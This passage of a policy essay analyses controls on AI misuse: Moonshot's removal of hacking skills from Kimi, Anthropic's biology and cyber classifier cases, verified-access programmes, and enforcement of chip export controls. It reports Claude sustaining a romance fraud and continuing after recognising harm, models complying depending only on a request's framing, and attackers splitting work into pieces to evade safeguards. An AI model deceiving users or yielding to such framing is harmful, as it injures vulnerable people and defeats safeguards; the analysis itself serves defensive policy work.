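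Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. In each task, the model received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to exploit the flaw and take control. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
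|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the score still rose by 48 points over Kimi K3, instead of 57, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. General coding practice evidently teaches much of what hacking requires, and a developer can't remove that without ruining the model's ability to program.

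*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The scores fit that aim. Without the cuts, Kimi would have beaten DeepSeek's model and given attackers a better free tool than they already had, but it now scores lower, so an attacker who cares only about this test would choose DeepSeek. However, Moonshot ran the test itself, including the comparison with DeepSeek.

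Someone who downloads the weights could try to teach the model what Moonshot left out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites research in which undoing the filtering of a model's initial training data took orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing other safeguards. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3. The model presumably kept what K3 had learned about hacking, so Moonshot's cuts may be easier to reverse. Moonshot also can't correct a mistake by recalling the weights, whereas Anthropic could retrain the Fable 5 classifier on its own servers within weeks.

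### Dual-use work that the classifiers allowed

In three of Anthropic's biology cases, the classifiers let most or all of the work through because Anthropic had designed them to. They are meant to stop novices from getting information that would give them access to known, potentially catastrophic weapons. Much legitimate science is outside that scope, and so is some science that could be dangerous.

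In one case, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The draft took about an hour and included the central hypothesis and experimental design. The application came from a laboratory associated with a state and described access to high-security facilities. Its stated aim was to make a virus less harmful, so the classifiers allowed it. Anthropic points out that the same understanding could help someone preserve or increase a virus's harmfulness.

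In another case, a researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of animal venoms and develop new molecules from them. The stated goal was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but the catalogue could also help someone develop paralysing agents. In the third case, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The request sounds suspicious, although scientists also keep unpublished work confidential.

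Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported regions. The company could enforce a rule about location without deciding whether the science was dangerous, which its classifiers could not do. In this respect the contract was more useful than the block, but only after Anthropic discovered where the users were.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone can't allow the beneficial work in such areas while preventing the harmful work. The three cases support this conclusion, but Anthropic chose them as illustrations, and they don't show how often such work occurs.

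### A fraud that looked like role-play

The dating-app fraud got past Claude for a different reason. Its conversations weren't about a dangerous subject, and nothing in them revealed that the studio had advertised real people. The studio had told Claude never to admit that it was automated, but a companion app might give the same instruction to keep a fictional character convincing. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks and stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled.

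Missing context explains only part of the model's failure. In a few of the sampled exchanges, some with customers who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway. Better training might have made it stop in those conversations. To block the rest, Anthropic would have needed either information from outside the conversations or a rule against this kind of role-play, and such a rule would also have affected honest companion apps.

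### When two people send the same request

When a penetration tester and an intruder send the same request, even a better classifier can't identify which one has the client's permission. More training can still improve the developer's estimate of what share of the senders are malicious.

Asking users to state their purpose doesn't help much either, because the intruder can claim a client's authorisation just as the tester can. A classifier that relied on these statements would repeat TRUSTe's mistake of trusting applicants' assessments of themselves.

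Linder and colleagues show that models are vulnerable to this. They wrote two requests that asked for identical actions: finding and copying files that might contain passwords, then deleting the records of having done so. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other because the introductions differed. The researchers propose that developers ignore stated intent and judge a cybersecurity request by its technical content, using five measures:

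- **Offensive action contribution** is the share of an attack that the answer would carry out.
- **Offensive risk** is the harm that could result if the user had hostile aims.
- **Technical complexity** is the level of expertise the answer demonstrates. If a request needs little expertise, answering it may give the user nothing that an internet search wouldn't.
- **Defensive benefit** is how much the answer could improve a system's security.
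- **Expected frequency for legitimate users** is how often such requests arise in normal defensive work.

A series of requests about the same private code illustrates the first measure. Checking the code for unused parts contributes nothing to an attack. Looking for common security flaws contributes a little, and writing a program to exploit them contributes meaningfully. If the user also asks the model to find vulnerable targets on the internet and run the program against them, the model would carry out nearly the whole attack.

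Cybersecurity experts applied the framework to the password request. They judged that answering it would contribute meaningfully to an attack of moderate risk and low to moderate complexity. The answer would have limited defensive benefit, and legitimate users would rarely ask for it. A cautious developer could refuse the request regardless of the introduction. The framework sets no cut-off, so a developer who tolerates more risk could decide differently, but would have to apply the same decision to both versions.

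Linder and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are expert judgments, not objective measurements, and that the framework can miss an attack split across several requests.

Another objection is that the framework discards useful evidence. Claims of good intent are unreliable because anyone can make them, but few honest users say they plan to commit a crime. Anthropic's September report describes an Iranian operator who used Claude to develop spying tools. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the work came in smaller pieces. A developer could therefore take admissions of bad intent seriously and ignore claims of good intent. This would mainly catch careless criminals, since Anthropic regards openly stated malice as a sign of an unsophisticated user.

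### Content harmful enough to block for everyone

A developer doesn't always need to know which sender is malicious. As with suspensions, it can compare the harm prevented with the cost to innocent users. If n honest people send a request for every malicious one, a block that prevents harm H and costs each honest user C is worth having when

H > n·C

Suppose a block turns away one malicious user and 10,000 honest users who each lose $50, so it costs the honest users $500,000. The developer should refuse all 10,001 people if the block prevents an expected $10 million of harm from a biological weapon, but if it prevents $20,000 of harm from a website break-in, the developer should answer them all or find a way to identify the malicious user.

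Anthropic reasoned this way when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. It expected to frustrate legitimate users but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. It also argued that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Biologists lost little compared with a delay, because they could not have used Fable 5 during that time either way, and everyone else got the model sooner. The fallback reduces C further, since biologists still get answers from a weaker model.

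Nobody can measure H well for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so a developer could justify almost any block by imagining a large enough disaster. A broad block can also prevent benefits that are just as hard to foresee. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by studying the toxic components of snake venom.

H also includes only the harm that the block prevents. Even an extremely dangerous request may not be worth blocking if the malicious user can get an equally good answer elsewhere. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give such a user capabilities unavailable anywhere else, which made the case for a broad block much stronger. That case will weaken if open-weight models acquire the same abilities.

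## Verifying who the user is

A penetration tester and an intruder can send the same request, so a developer that wants to help only the tester needs evidence from outside the conversation. The developer can ask for a passport, a company registration or proof of past work, and unlock more capabilities for users who provide that evidence. This helps only if the check is harder for intruders to pass than for testers.

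### When a check separates users

In 1973, Michael Spence modeled how an education requirement can separate workers whom employers cannot otherwise tell apart. Some workers produce 1 unit and others produce 2. Each unit of education costs the more productive workers 0.5 and the others 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers will spend 0.75 on education to earn an extra 1, but the others won't spend 1.5 for the same raise. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the groups, even if the education teaches nothing useful.

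Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 how the side with less information can sort people by offering them a choice. An insurer sells full cover at a high price per dollar of cover and partial cover at a low one. People who expect to claim buy full cover, and safer people buy partial cover. This leaves the safer customers with less cover than they would buy if insurers could identify them.

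A developer with a verification programme also offers users a choice between a restricted model with no extra checks and a less restricted one with checks. The check separates legitimate users from malicious ones if only the legitimate ones find the wider access worth the burden of being checked.

Suppose the access is worth $10,000 a year to a freelance tester and $20,000 to an intruder. Any flat fee high enough to deter the intruder would also deter the tester. Asking for evidence of real work might deter only the intruder. If the tester has to spend $500 gathering documents and the intruder has to spend $30,000 building a convincing fake company, only the tester applies, because the intruder would spend more than the access is worth.

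Now suppose the intruder can buy an approved account, or the stolen identity needed to open one, for $2,000. An intruder who expects to make $18,000 will pay that, so the check no longer separates the intruder from the tester. More paperwork won't help if the bought identity already satisfies it. If the paperwork raises the tester's costs above $10,000, the tester leaves and the intruder stays, which is adverse selection.

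As with replacement accounts after a ban, the purchase pays off only if the account lasts long enough for the intruder to recover the $2,000, which takes 37 days at about $55 a day. A check that some people can cheat may therefore be good enough if the developer keeps monitoring the people who pass it.

### OpenAI's programme for security work

In February 2026, OpenAI launched a programme that uses a user's identity, as well as the content of a request, to decide what to allow. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the company's restrictions on dual-use requests had obstructed honest work.

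Individual applicants have to pass a government ID check and "know your customer" checks like those banks use. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, a company called Persona runs the process, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Enterprises apply through an administrator and may have to describe their security work and the account they will use for it.

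In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes a layer of automated screening from general-purpose models for work such as incident response. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of requests for advanced attack techniques. Daybreak Blue raised this only to 2.0% because the model's trained refusals remained, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

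Approved users are still monitored and must follow OpenAI's usage policies. They may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not extend their access to their customers. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported thousands of users in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, but it didn't report how many applicants OpenAI turned away.

OpenAI announced that individual members would also need a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential stored on a physical device, from 1 September, or from 1 October for existing members. The identity check links a person to an account once, while the passkey protects the account at every login, so an approved account is harder to steal. Its owner could still sell it along with the device, and a criminal could still open one with somebody else's documents.

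Verification also burdens honest members. Anyone who loses approval because their account no longer meets the security requirements has to verify their identity again. OpenAI removed some individuals' access because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised, but the people affected had to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

### Anthropic's cyber and biology programmes

Anthropic's cyber programme originally had one level of access. Since October 2026 it has had three, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains:

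| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis | Individuals and organisations | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of power grids and other critical systems | Organisations | 25 | None set |

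Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. This partly avoids TRUSTe's mistake of relying on applicants' own assessments, but Anthropic still relies on what organisations report about many of their security controls.

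Anthropic still monitors members after approving them. It normally requires them to let it retain their data, though some organisations are exempt, and its staff can review activity that automated systems flag. Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic says high demand is delaying Red Team reviews, but it gives no figures for applications or refusals.

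The Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the biology safeguards instead. Approval for one programme doesn't carry over to the other. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the biology programme as invitation-only in September, while Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says researchers can apply. Anthropic reserves its Mythos models for vetted users. Mythos 5.1 and the public Fable 5.1 share an underlying model, so a vetted biologist mainly gains fewer restrictions.

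For one of its biology programmes, OpenAI asks organisations for information about themselves and their proposed research. Another, described in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, which also considers their biosafety and security controls.

### Identity checks on ordinary accounts

People who aren't seeking special access may also have to identify themselves. Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to ask users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to verify their age or identity "in certain circumstances". Techzine reported that the company might store a scan of the user's ID, a photo or video, and a template of the user's facial geometry. The change does not cover business accounts.

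Techzine suggested that Anthropic might have wanted identity checks as a way to restore the models it withdrew in June, when the US government barred foreign users from them. The checks could also make it harder to open many fake accounts for distillation.

Passing the identity check mainly lets users keep the access they already have, and it isn't clear what happens to those who refuse it. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reported that Anthropic could ban accounts that failed its checks. Accounts that pass are still subject to Anthropic's ordinary classifiers and monitoring.

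This makes screening less worthwhile than in the cyber programme. A novelist gains no new capability from a face scan and may find it easier to switch to another model, while a criminal with a supply of stolen identities may stay. Checking only accounts that already look suspicious would spare most honest users, although some honest users' accounts will look suspicious too.

### Anthropic's argument about biology

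Anthropic argues that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to provide frontier biological capabilities, because classifiers can't reliably establish the purpose of dual-use research. Even the researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

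The developer therefore needs to know who is doing the work and for whom. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. This combination led Anthropic to investigate, and it found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days and was soon using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

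The case supports Anthropic's view that a user's institution can be informative, but it is less clear that verification would identify the dangerous researchers. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its five biology cases intended harm, and at least one worked in what it calls a credible institutional context. Some might have passed a check of their scientific credentials. A trusted-user programme could have excluded them because of their country or their institution's military links, but these are only rough evidence of intent. An honest scientist at Biopreparat might also have passed a check that didn't look closely at the institution.

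Anthropic's cases are therefore good evidence against relying on classifiers alone, but weaker evidence that trusted-user programmes would be safe. The general approach also has support outside the AI companies. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out a way to control access to specialised biology models.

### Privacy and people without credentials

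A leaked database of ID scans and facial templates could do lasting harm because users can't change their faces the way they can change a password. Some people, such as dissidents researching government surveillance, also have good reasons not to identify themselves. A developer can reduce these risks by asking for documents only when someone wants a riskier capability and deleting them after the check, but it can't keep the users it verifies completely anonymous.

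Monitoring raises a separate privacy problem, because a security team may be unwilling to let a developer store details of its weaknesses. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, which should help large customers more than individual researchers.

Independent researchers can't apply as individuals for the top tiers of either company's cyber programme, although Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were experiencing high refusal rates. Daybreak Blue, the only OpenAI tier open to individual applicants, keeps the standard safeguards on the company's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Passing every identity check therefore doesn't reduce the refusals an individual gets from those models.

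Small testing firms without an accreditation or a public vulnerability credit can instead show Anthropic a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, evidence of recent client work and at least two testers with recognised certifications. A freelancer working alone can't meet the last condition.

An established reputation helps users get approved. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. The newsletter suggests that Anthropic looks for public work such as conference talks and published vulnerabilities. Newcomers have no such work and may need access to produce it.

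Better design could solve much of this problem. A developer could let an accredited professional vouch for a newcomer, or let a freelancer use wider capabilities only on a client's systems after the client confirms permission. OpenAI's $1 billion commitment to defenders with limited resources, which includes subsidised access and training, addresses the cost but doesn't help people who can afford the service and don't qualify for it. In biology, Anthropic has said that some projects in its rare-disease grant programme may be eligible for exemptions from its classifiers, which could help small research groups.

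### Developers as gatekeepers

Verification also gives companies power over who may do certain kinds of work. Forkast describes the issue in biology as "who gets to control the terms of access". A university that loses access to a frontier model may fall behind a rival that keeps it, even if neither has done anything wrong.

*OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, a summary of an OpenAI announcement, presents objective identity checks as a way to avoid arbitrary decisions. But OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, a much more subjective judgment than whether a passport is genuine. If someone fails verification, OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it.

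Anthropic considers factors that an honest applicant may be unable to change, including the risk that someone diverts the capabilities or that a government compels access to them. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These security concerns are reasonable, but they can exclude a company because of where it operates. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access, so a foreign power company may need approval from two outside organisations to test its own grid with this access.

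A rejected applicant to Anthropic's programme can reapply after seven days, but published criteria, specific reasons for refusal and an independent appeal would do more to prevent unfair decisions. Even with these safeguards, the developer would keep its power, since it would still choose the criteria and could withdraw the programme.

### Approved users who misuse access

Verification can't prevent moral hazard among genuine professionals, and it can miss people who were already dishonest. One attacker suspected of links to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the attacker had a record that would help in an application for verification.

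OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse. The programmes reduce the remaining risk by limiting what each person can do and monitoring their use. Anthropic requires background checks for Red Team Access and restricts it to the team named in the application. It also advises organisations to give employees the lowest tier they need.

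Approved accounts also need extra protection from thieves. Anthropic currently requires Defense Access members to replace their API keys at least every seven days. Under this rule, the ShinyHunters affiliate who used a stolen key for three weeks would have needed another within a week. The two higher tiers don't allow API keys, and from 15 December Defense Access won't allow long-lived ones.

### Giving the user something to lose

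Verification also makes contract terms more effective because it leaves fewer users judgment-proof. A developer that knows a firm's legal name can sue it, report it to the police or refuse its next application.

Suppose a small testing firm could make $20,000 by breaking into a company without permission, and the developer has a 20% chance of catching it. If the firm uses an anonymous account worth $200, its expected loss is $40. If the developer has verified the firm, getting caught could lose it access worth $50,000 over several years and $100,000 of work from clients who hear about it. Its expected loss is then $30,000, more than it would make from the break-in, so it obeys.

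Applicants also make specific promises that a developer can check later. An in-house red team applying to Anthropic must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic can't see every authorisation, but it can ask for one when an account looks suspicious. Proving that a firm had no permission may be easier than proving that it intended harm.

The application can also give Anthropic a direct agreement with an organisation that uses Claude through another company's product. According to documentation for the coding tool Cursor, reproduced by Tech Dev Notes (2026), customers who apply for the cyber programme are agreeing to Anthropic's terms, not Cursor's.

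None of this deters someone using a stolen identity. A user with no money who signs up under their real name may still fear a ban if they can't easily get another identity. Verification strengthens the contract most when the user gives their real identity, has a business or reputation to protect, and expects to need access again.

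## What export-control enforcement shows

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions depend heavily on buyers to identify themselves truthfully and promise not to pass the chips on. AI developers ask much the same of their users, but the government can punish violations with prison sentences and fines of hundreds of millions of dollars. The government's enforcement record therefore gives some idea of how well such promises work when strong penalties back them.

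### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the export-control system. Exporters need a licence to ship the most capable chips to China and some other countries, or to supply any organisation on the Entity List, which names parties that BIS considers a risk. A buyer may have to sign an end-user statement saying who will use the goods, where and for what. The exporter is supposed to notice if the buyer's account is implausible, and officials visit a few buyers to check whether the goods are still there.

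| Export control | Closest AI usage control |
|---|---|
| Licence before a sale | Verified access |
| Entity List | A list of banned users or unsupported countries |
| End-user statement | Accepting the usage policy |
| Exporter's checks on its buyers | Making a business responsible for its end users |
| Official visit to the buyer | Investigating a flagged account |
| Fine, prison or loss of export rights | Suspension or a lawsuit |

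Licensing mostly burdens people who intend to obey. The Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reported that licensing officers had stopped processing applications for months early that year.

Smugglers don't apply for export licenses, so they avoid the wait for approval. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found reports that smuggled chips reached Chinese buyers within weeks in 2024 and cost little more than legal chips in the United States. These delivery times aren't strictly comparable with the 62-day average for license applications, because that average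 covers all kinds of goods and hardly anyone applies to send banned chips to China. But a system that delays honest buyers more than dishonest ones meets one of the conditions for adverse selection.

The rules also give exporters a reason not to investigate their customers. Grunewald and Fist explain that an exporter faces criminal penalties only for wilful violations. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that the company knew, but has reportedly been reluctant to. A chip company that investigates may therefore learn something that makes its next sale a crime. Anthropic's terms are stricter as written, because they hold a business responsible for everything its users do, whether or not it knew.

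CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certifying chip distributors and requiring exporters to use approved shipping companies. This would be a form of verified access for the middlemen, who handle the chips after the manufacturer can no longer track them.

### How much officials can check

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) gives the previous year's figure as over 1,400 checks in 60 countries. Only 54 of the 1,840 took place before BIS decided on a licence. The other 97% came after the goods had shipped, when BIS can investigate a bad result but can't recover a chip that is already in China.

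BIS officers stationed abroad carried out about 88% of the checks. According to the House amendment, BIS had only 11 such officers in 2025, so each averaged nearly three checks a week on top of their other work. Staffing has since increased. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), who runs BIS, testified that the enforcement unit had 299 positions, with 25 officials overseas and a budget of $122 million. Kessler asked Congress for 669 positions, 65 overseas officials and $301 million, and said the unit had more cases and leads than it could handle.

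The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examines checks under the controls on Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. It does not cover AI chips, but the same bureau ran both sets of controls. Specialists searched millions of shipping records, largely by hand, for transactions worth checking. They had no common method, and one looked back 12 months while another went back five years. An officer then visited the buyer and recommended a rating. Of 676 checks, 544 were favourable and 38 unfavourable. Officers could not complete the other 94, for example because nobody could find the company.

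BIS often followed up poorly even when a check raised doubts. Its policy required staff to put the parties in those 94 incomplete checks on a watch list, which should take days. Staff did so promptly in 26 cases, took more than a year in 23, and never did it in 15. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks produced no investigative lead. The auditors also found that BIS checks less than 1% of exported items and has no real way to measure whether the checks improve compliance.

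Inspectors can complete an inspection and still reach the wrong conclusion. Grunewald and Fist describe a Chinese company that used a Malaysian shell company to order about 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips for $120 million. The order was large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia's own staff. The chips stayed in Malaysia for some weeks and then went to China.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity and records the spread of the results.

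In Grunewald and Fist's main scenario, many small sellers each obtain chips through shell companies. Journalists had found about 70 sellers advertising banned chips, and the researchers found a similar number when they searched three Chinese marketplaces themselves. They therefore assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. A second scenario adds one to ten cloud companies that each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40% to 99% of them. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that small sellers were the only major route, a 20% chance that both routes operated, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

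The estimate depends mainly on how many large sellers the journalists missed. At the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, 75 sellers would each sell 130 chips a month, or 117,000 a year in total. But the average seller in the news reports sold only about 200 chips a year, or 17 a month. At that rate, 75 sellers would sell about 15,000 a year. Single orders of more than 2,000 chips show that some large sellers exist. But journalists are more likely to hear about big orders than small ones, and Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that they focused on how smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated its difficulties.

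A later estimate is higher and covers a longer period. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that chips smuggled through the end of 2025 had the computing power of 660,000 H100s (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of China's total. It combines one estimate based on chips leaving legal supply chains with another based on sales inside China. The two roughly agree, but the sales estimate uses much of the CNAS method, so it isn't independent support for the CNAS figure.

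Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of them. To account for undetected smuggling, the researchers assumed that authorities and journalists had detected between 10% and 80% of the total, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any reduction for false allegations, the 282,000 would imply a total of about 350,000 if 80% was detected and 2.8 million if 10% was.

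Chips clearly get past the controls, but the smuggling estimates don't show that the controls are useless. When asked about financing in 2024, DeepSeek's founder said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The estimates also leave out buyers who obeyed the rule and gave up.

### Firms with assets and companies without them

The largest penalties of 2025 and 2026 fell on well-known companies. Prosecutions of people who allegedly worked through little-known companies involve much larger shipments.

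| Case | Goods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence Design Systems | Chip-design tools | Guilty plea; over $140 million |
| Applied Materials | Chip-making equipment | $252 million settlement |
| Bosch | Microelectronics and car software | $36 million settlement |
| Three people in the Super Micro case | $2.5 billion of servers (alleged) | Charged in March 2026; more charges since |
| Owner of a small California technology firm | Over $300 million of servers (alleged) | Arrested in October 2026 |

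Cadence sold design tools to a Chinese military university that had been on the Entity List since February 2015. The Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes at least 59 exports through September 2020. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, puts the sales at $45.3 million, so Cadence paid about three times what it received. Even if every dollar had been profit, a one-in-three chance of that penalty would have made the sales a loss on average.

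Cadence sold to the listed customer anyway. Its export control officer emailed staff about the listing the same day, but employees of its Chinese subsidiary hid the customer's identity from compliance staff. Those employees earned commissions for meeting sales targets, while the assets and reputation at risk were the company's. An AI developer faces the same problem when it relies on a large customer to control thousands of employees, because the threat of losing the account may not worry the employee who breaks the rule.

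In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026), the official in charge of export enforcement, testified that the maximum civil fine is too low to deter violations. The maximum is twice the value of the unlawful sale or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Suppose a firm would make $2 million on a forbidden $10 million sale. The maximum fine of $20 million deters it if the chance of getting caught is above 10%. If the chance is only 5%, the fine would need to exceed $40 million. Criminal fines and lost customers add to the total, so a company like Cadence can pay more than twice the value of its unlawful sales.

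Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Kessler contrasts this with earlier years, when too many businesses treated export controls as "a cost of doing business". The figures don't establish that contrast, though it may be right. Cadence's civil penalty of $95 million made up nearly 90% of all the civil penalties that BIS imposed in 2025, and it punished conduct that had ended four years earlier. The increase shows that the government is punishing violations more, but it will take longer to learn whether firms are committing fewer of them.

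A fine deters a shell company much less. Grunewald and Fist report that someone can set one up in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, but uncovering what it did can take years. Epoch AI lists one alleged operation whose chips cost about $50 million and resold for $103 million. If the shell company cost $5,000, closing it after the sale would be no punishment. Replacement accounts in the distillation campaigns pose the same problem, with far less money involved.

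*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes four prosecutions in which eleven people face charges and two have pleaded guilty. In each case, American suppliers sold the chips legally and someone further down the chain diverted them. One of the buyers was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company. The Department of Justice announced an October arrest in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), and the charges are still unproven.

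The government can punish some of these people even if they have no assets, because it can imprison them. BIS investigations led to 65 convictions and a total of 2,668 months in prison in fiscal year 2025, although those convicted include gun and drug smugglers as well as people who exported technology. Brokers who stay abroad are harder to imprison. A developer can't imprison anyone, so a judgment-proof user has even less to fear from a usage policy than a chip smuggler has from the law.

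Prosecutors accuse a co-founder and board member of the server company Super Micro, along with others, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China through Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that a broker admitted breaking the rules, while the co-founder denies the charges. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged another defendant in December and allege that the scheme passed US inspections after the real servers had gone. If the allegations are true, wealth and standing did not deter the people involved, perhaps because they didn't expect to be caught.

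### Replacing a promise with a location check

An end-user statement is a promise about where a chip will stay. Location verification would let the chip's owner prove it. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a short message, known as a ping, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so with c for the speed of light and t for the time until the reply arrives, the chip's distance d satisfies

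d ≤ c·t / 2

The division by two accounts for the round trip. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 3,000 km in that time, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

A slow reply is much less informative. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in China or in Malaysia on a congested network. The test can therefore prove that a chip is outside China, but not that it is inside. A chip that fails to answer might be in Shenzhen, or it might be switched off or broken. The system also has to make sure that the reply comes from the right chip.

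Grunewald and Fist propose that owners verify each chip within a month of shipping and regularly afterwards. Chip designers could add the verification feature to existing products through a software update, without getting access to the owner's data. If a batch stopped responding, the seller would know which customer had bought it and could tell BIS. This would raise the chance of detection for every buyer, whereas 11 or 25 officers can visit only a few. An owner who has already smuggled a chip would have little reason to install the update, so the feature would mainly help with future sales.

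In the terms used for AI services, this is detection rather than blocking, because a chip in China would fail the test and keep running. The check also doesn't identify who is using a chip. Epoch AI notes that Chinese customers can generally rent computing power abroad legally, subject to some restrictions, and a rented chip in Malaysia would pass the test every time. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found advanced chips at Chinese-owned companies inside the United States, some of which leased or resold them to firms in Southeast Asia. A location check could detect that chips had moved, but it could not detect a change in who controlled a chip that stayed in place.

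Congress has been considering such a requirement in the Chip Security Act since May 2025. The version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August would require location verification on controlled chips within a year of the law taking effect. A House committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's annual defence bill was due to include it, though much about that bill remained unsettled.

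The law's wording determines how far it would replace promises. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted pings, but also periodic audits or certificates from an American company that all its chips were accounted for. An exporter could have met the requirement for a "chip security mechanism" partly with another signed statement.

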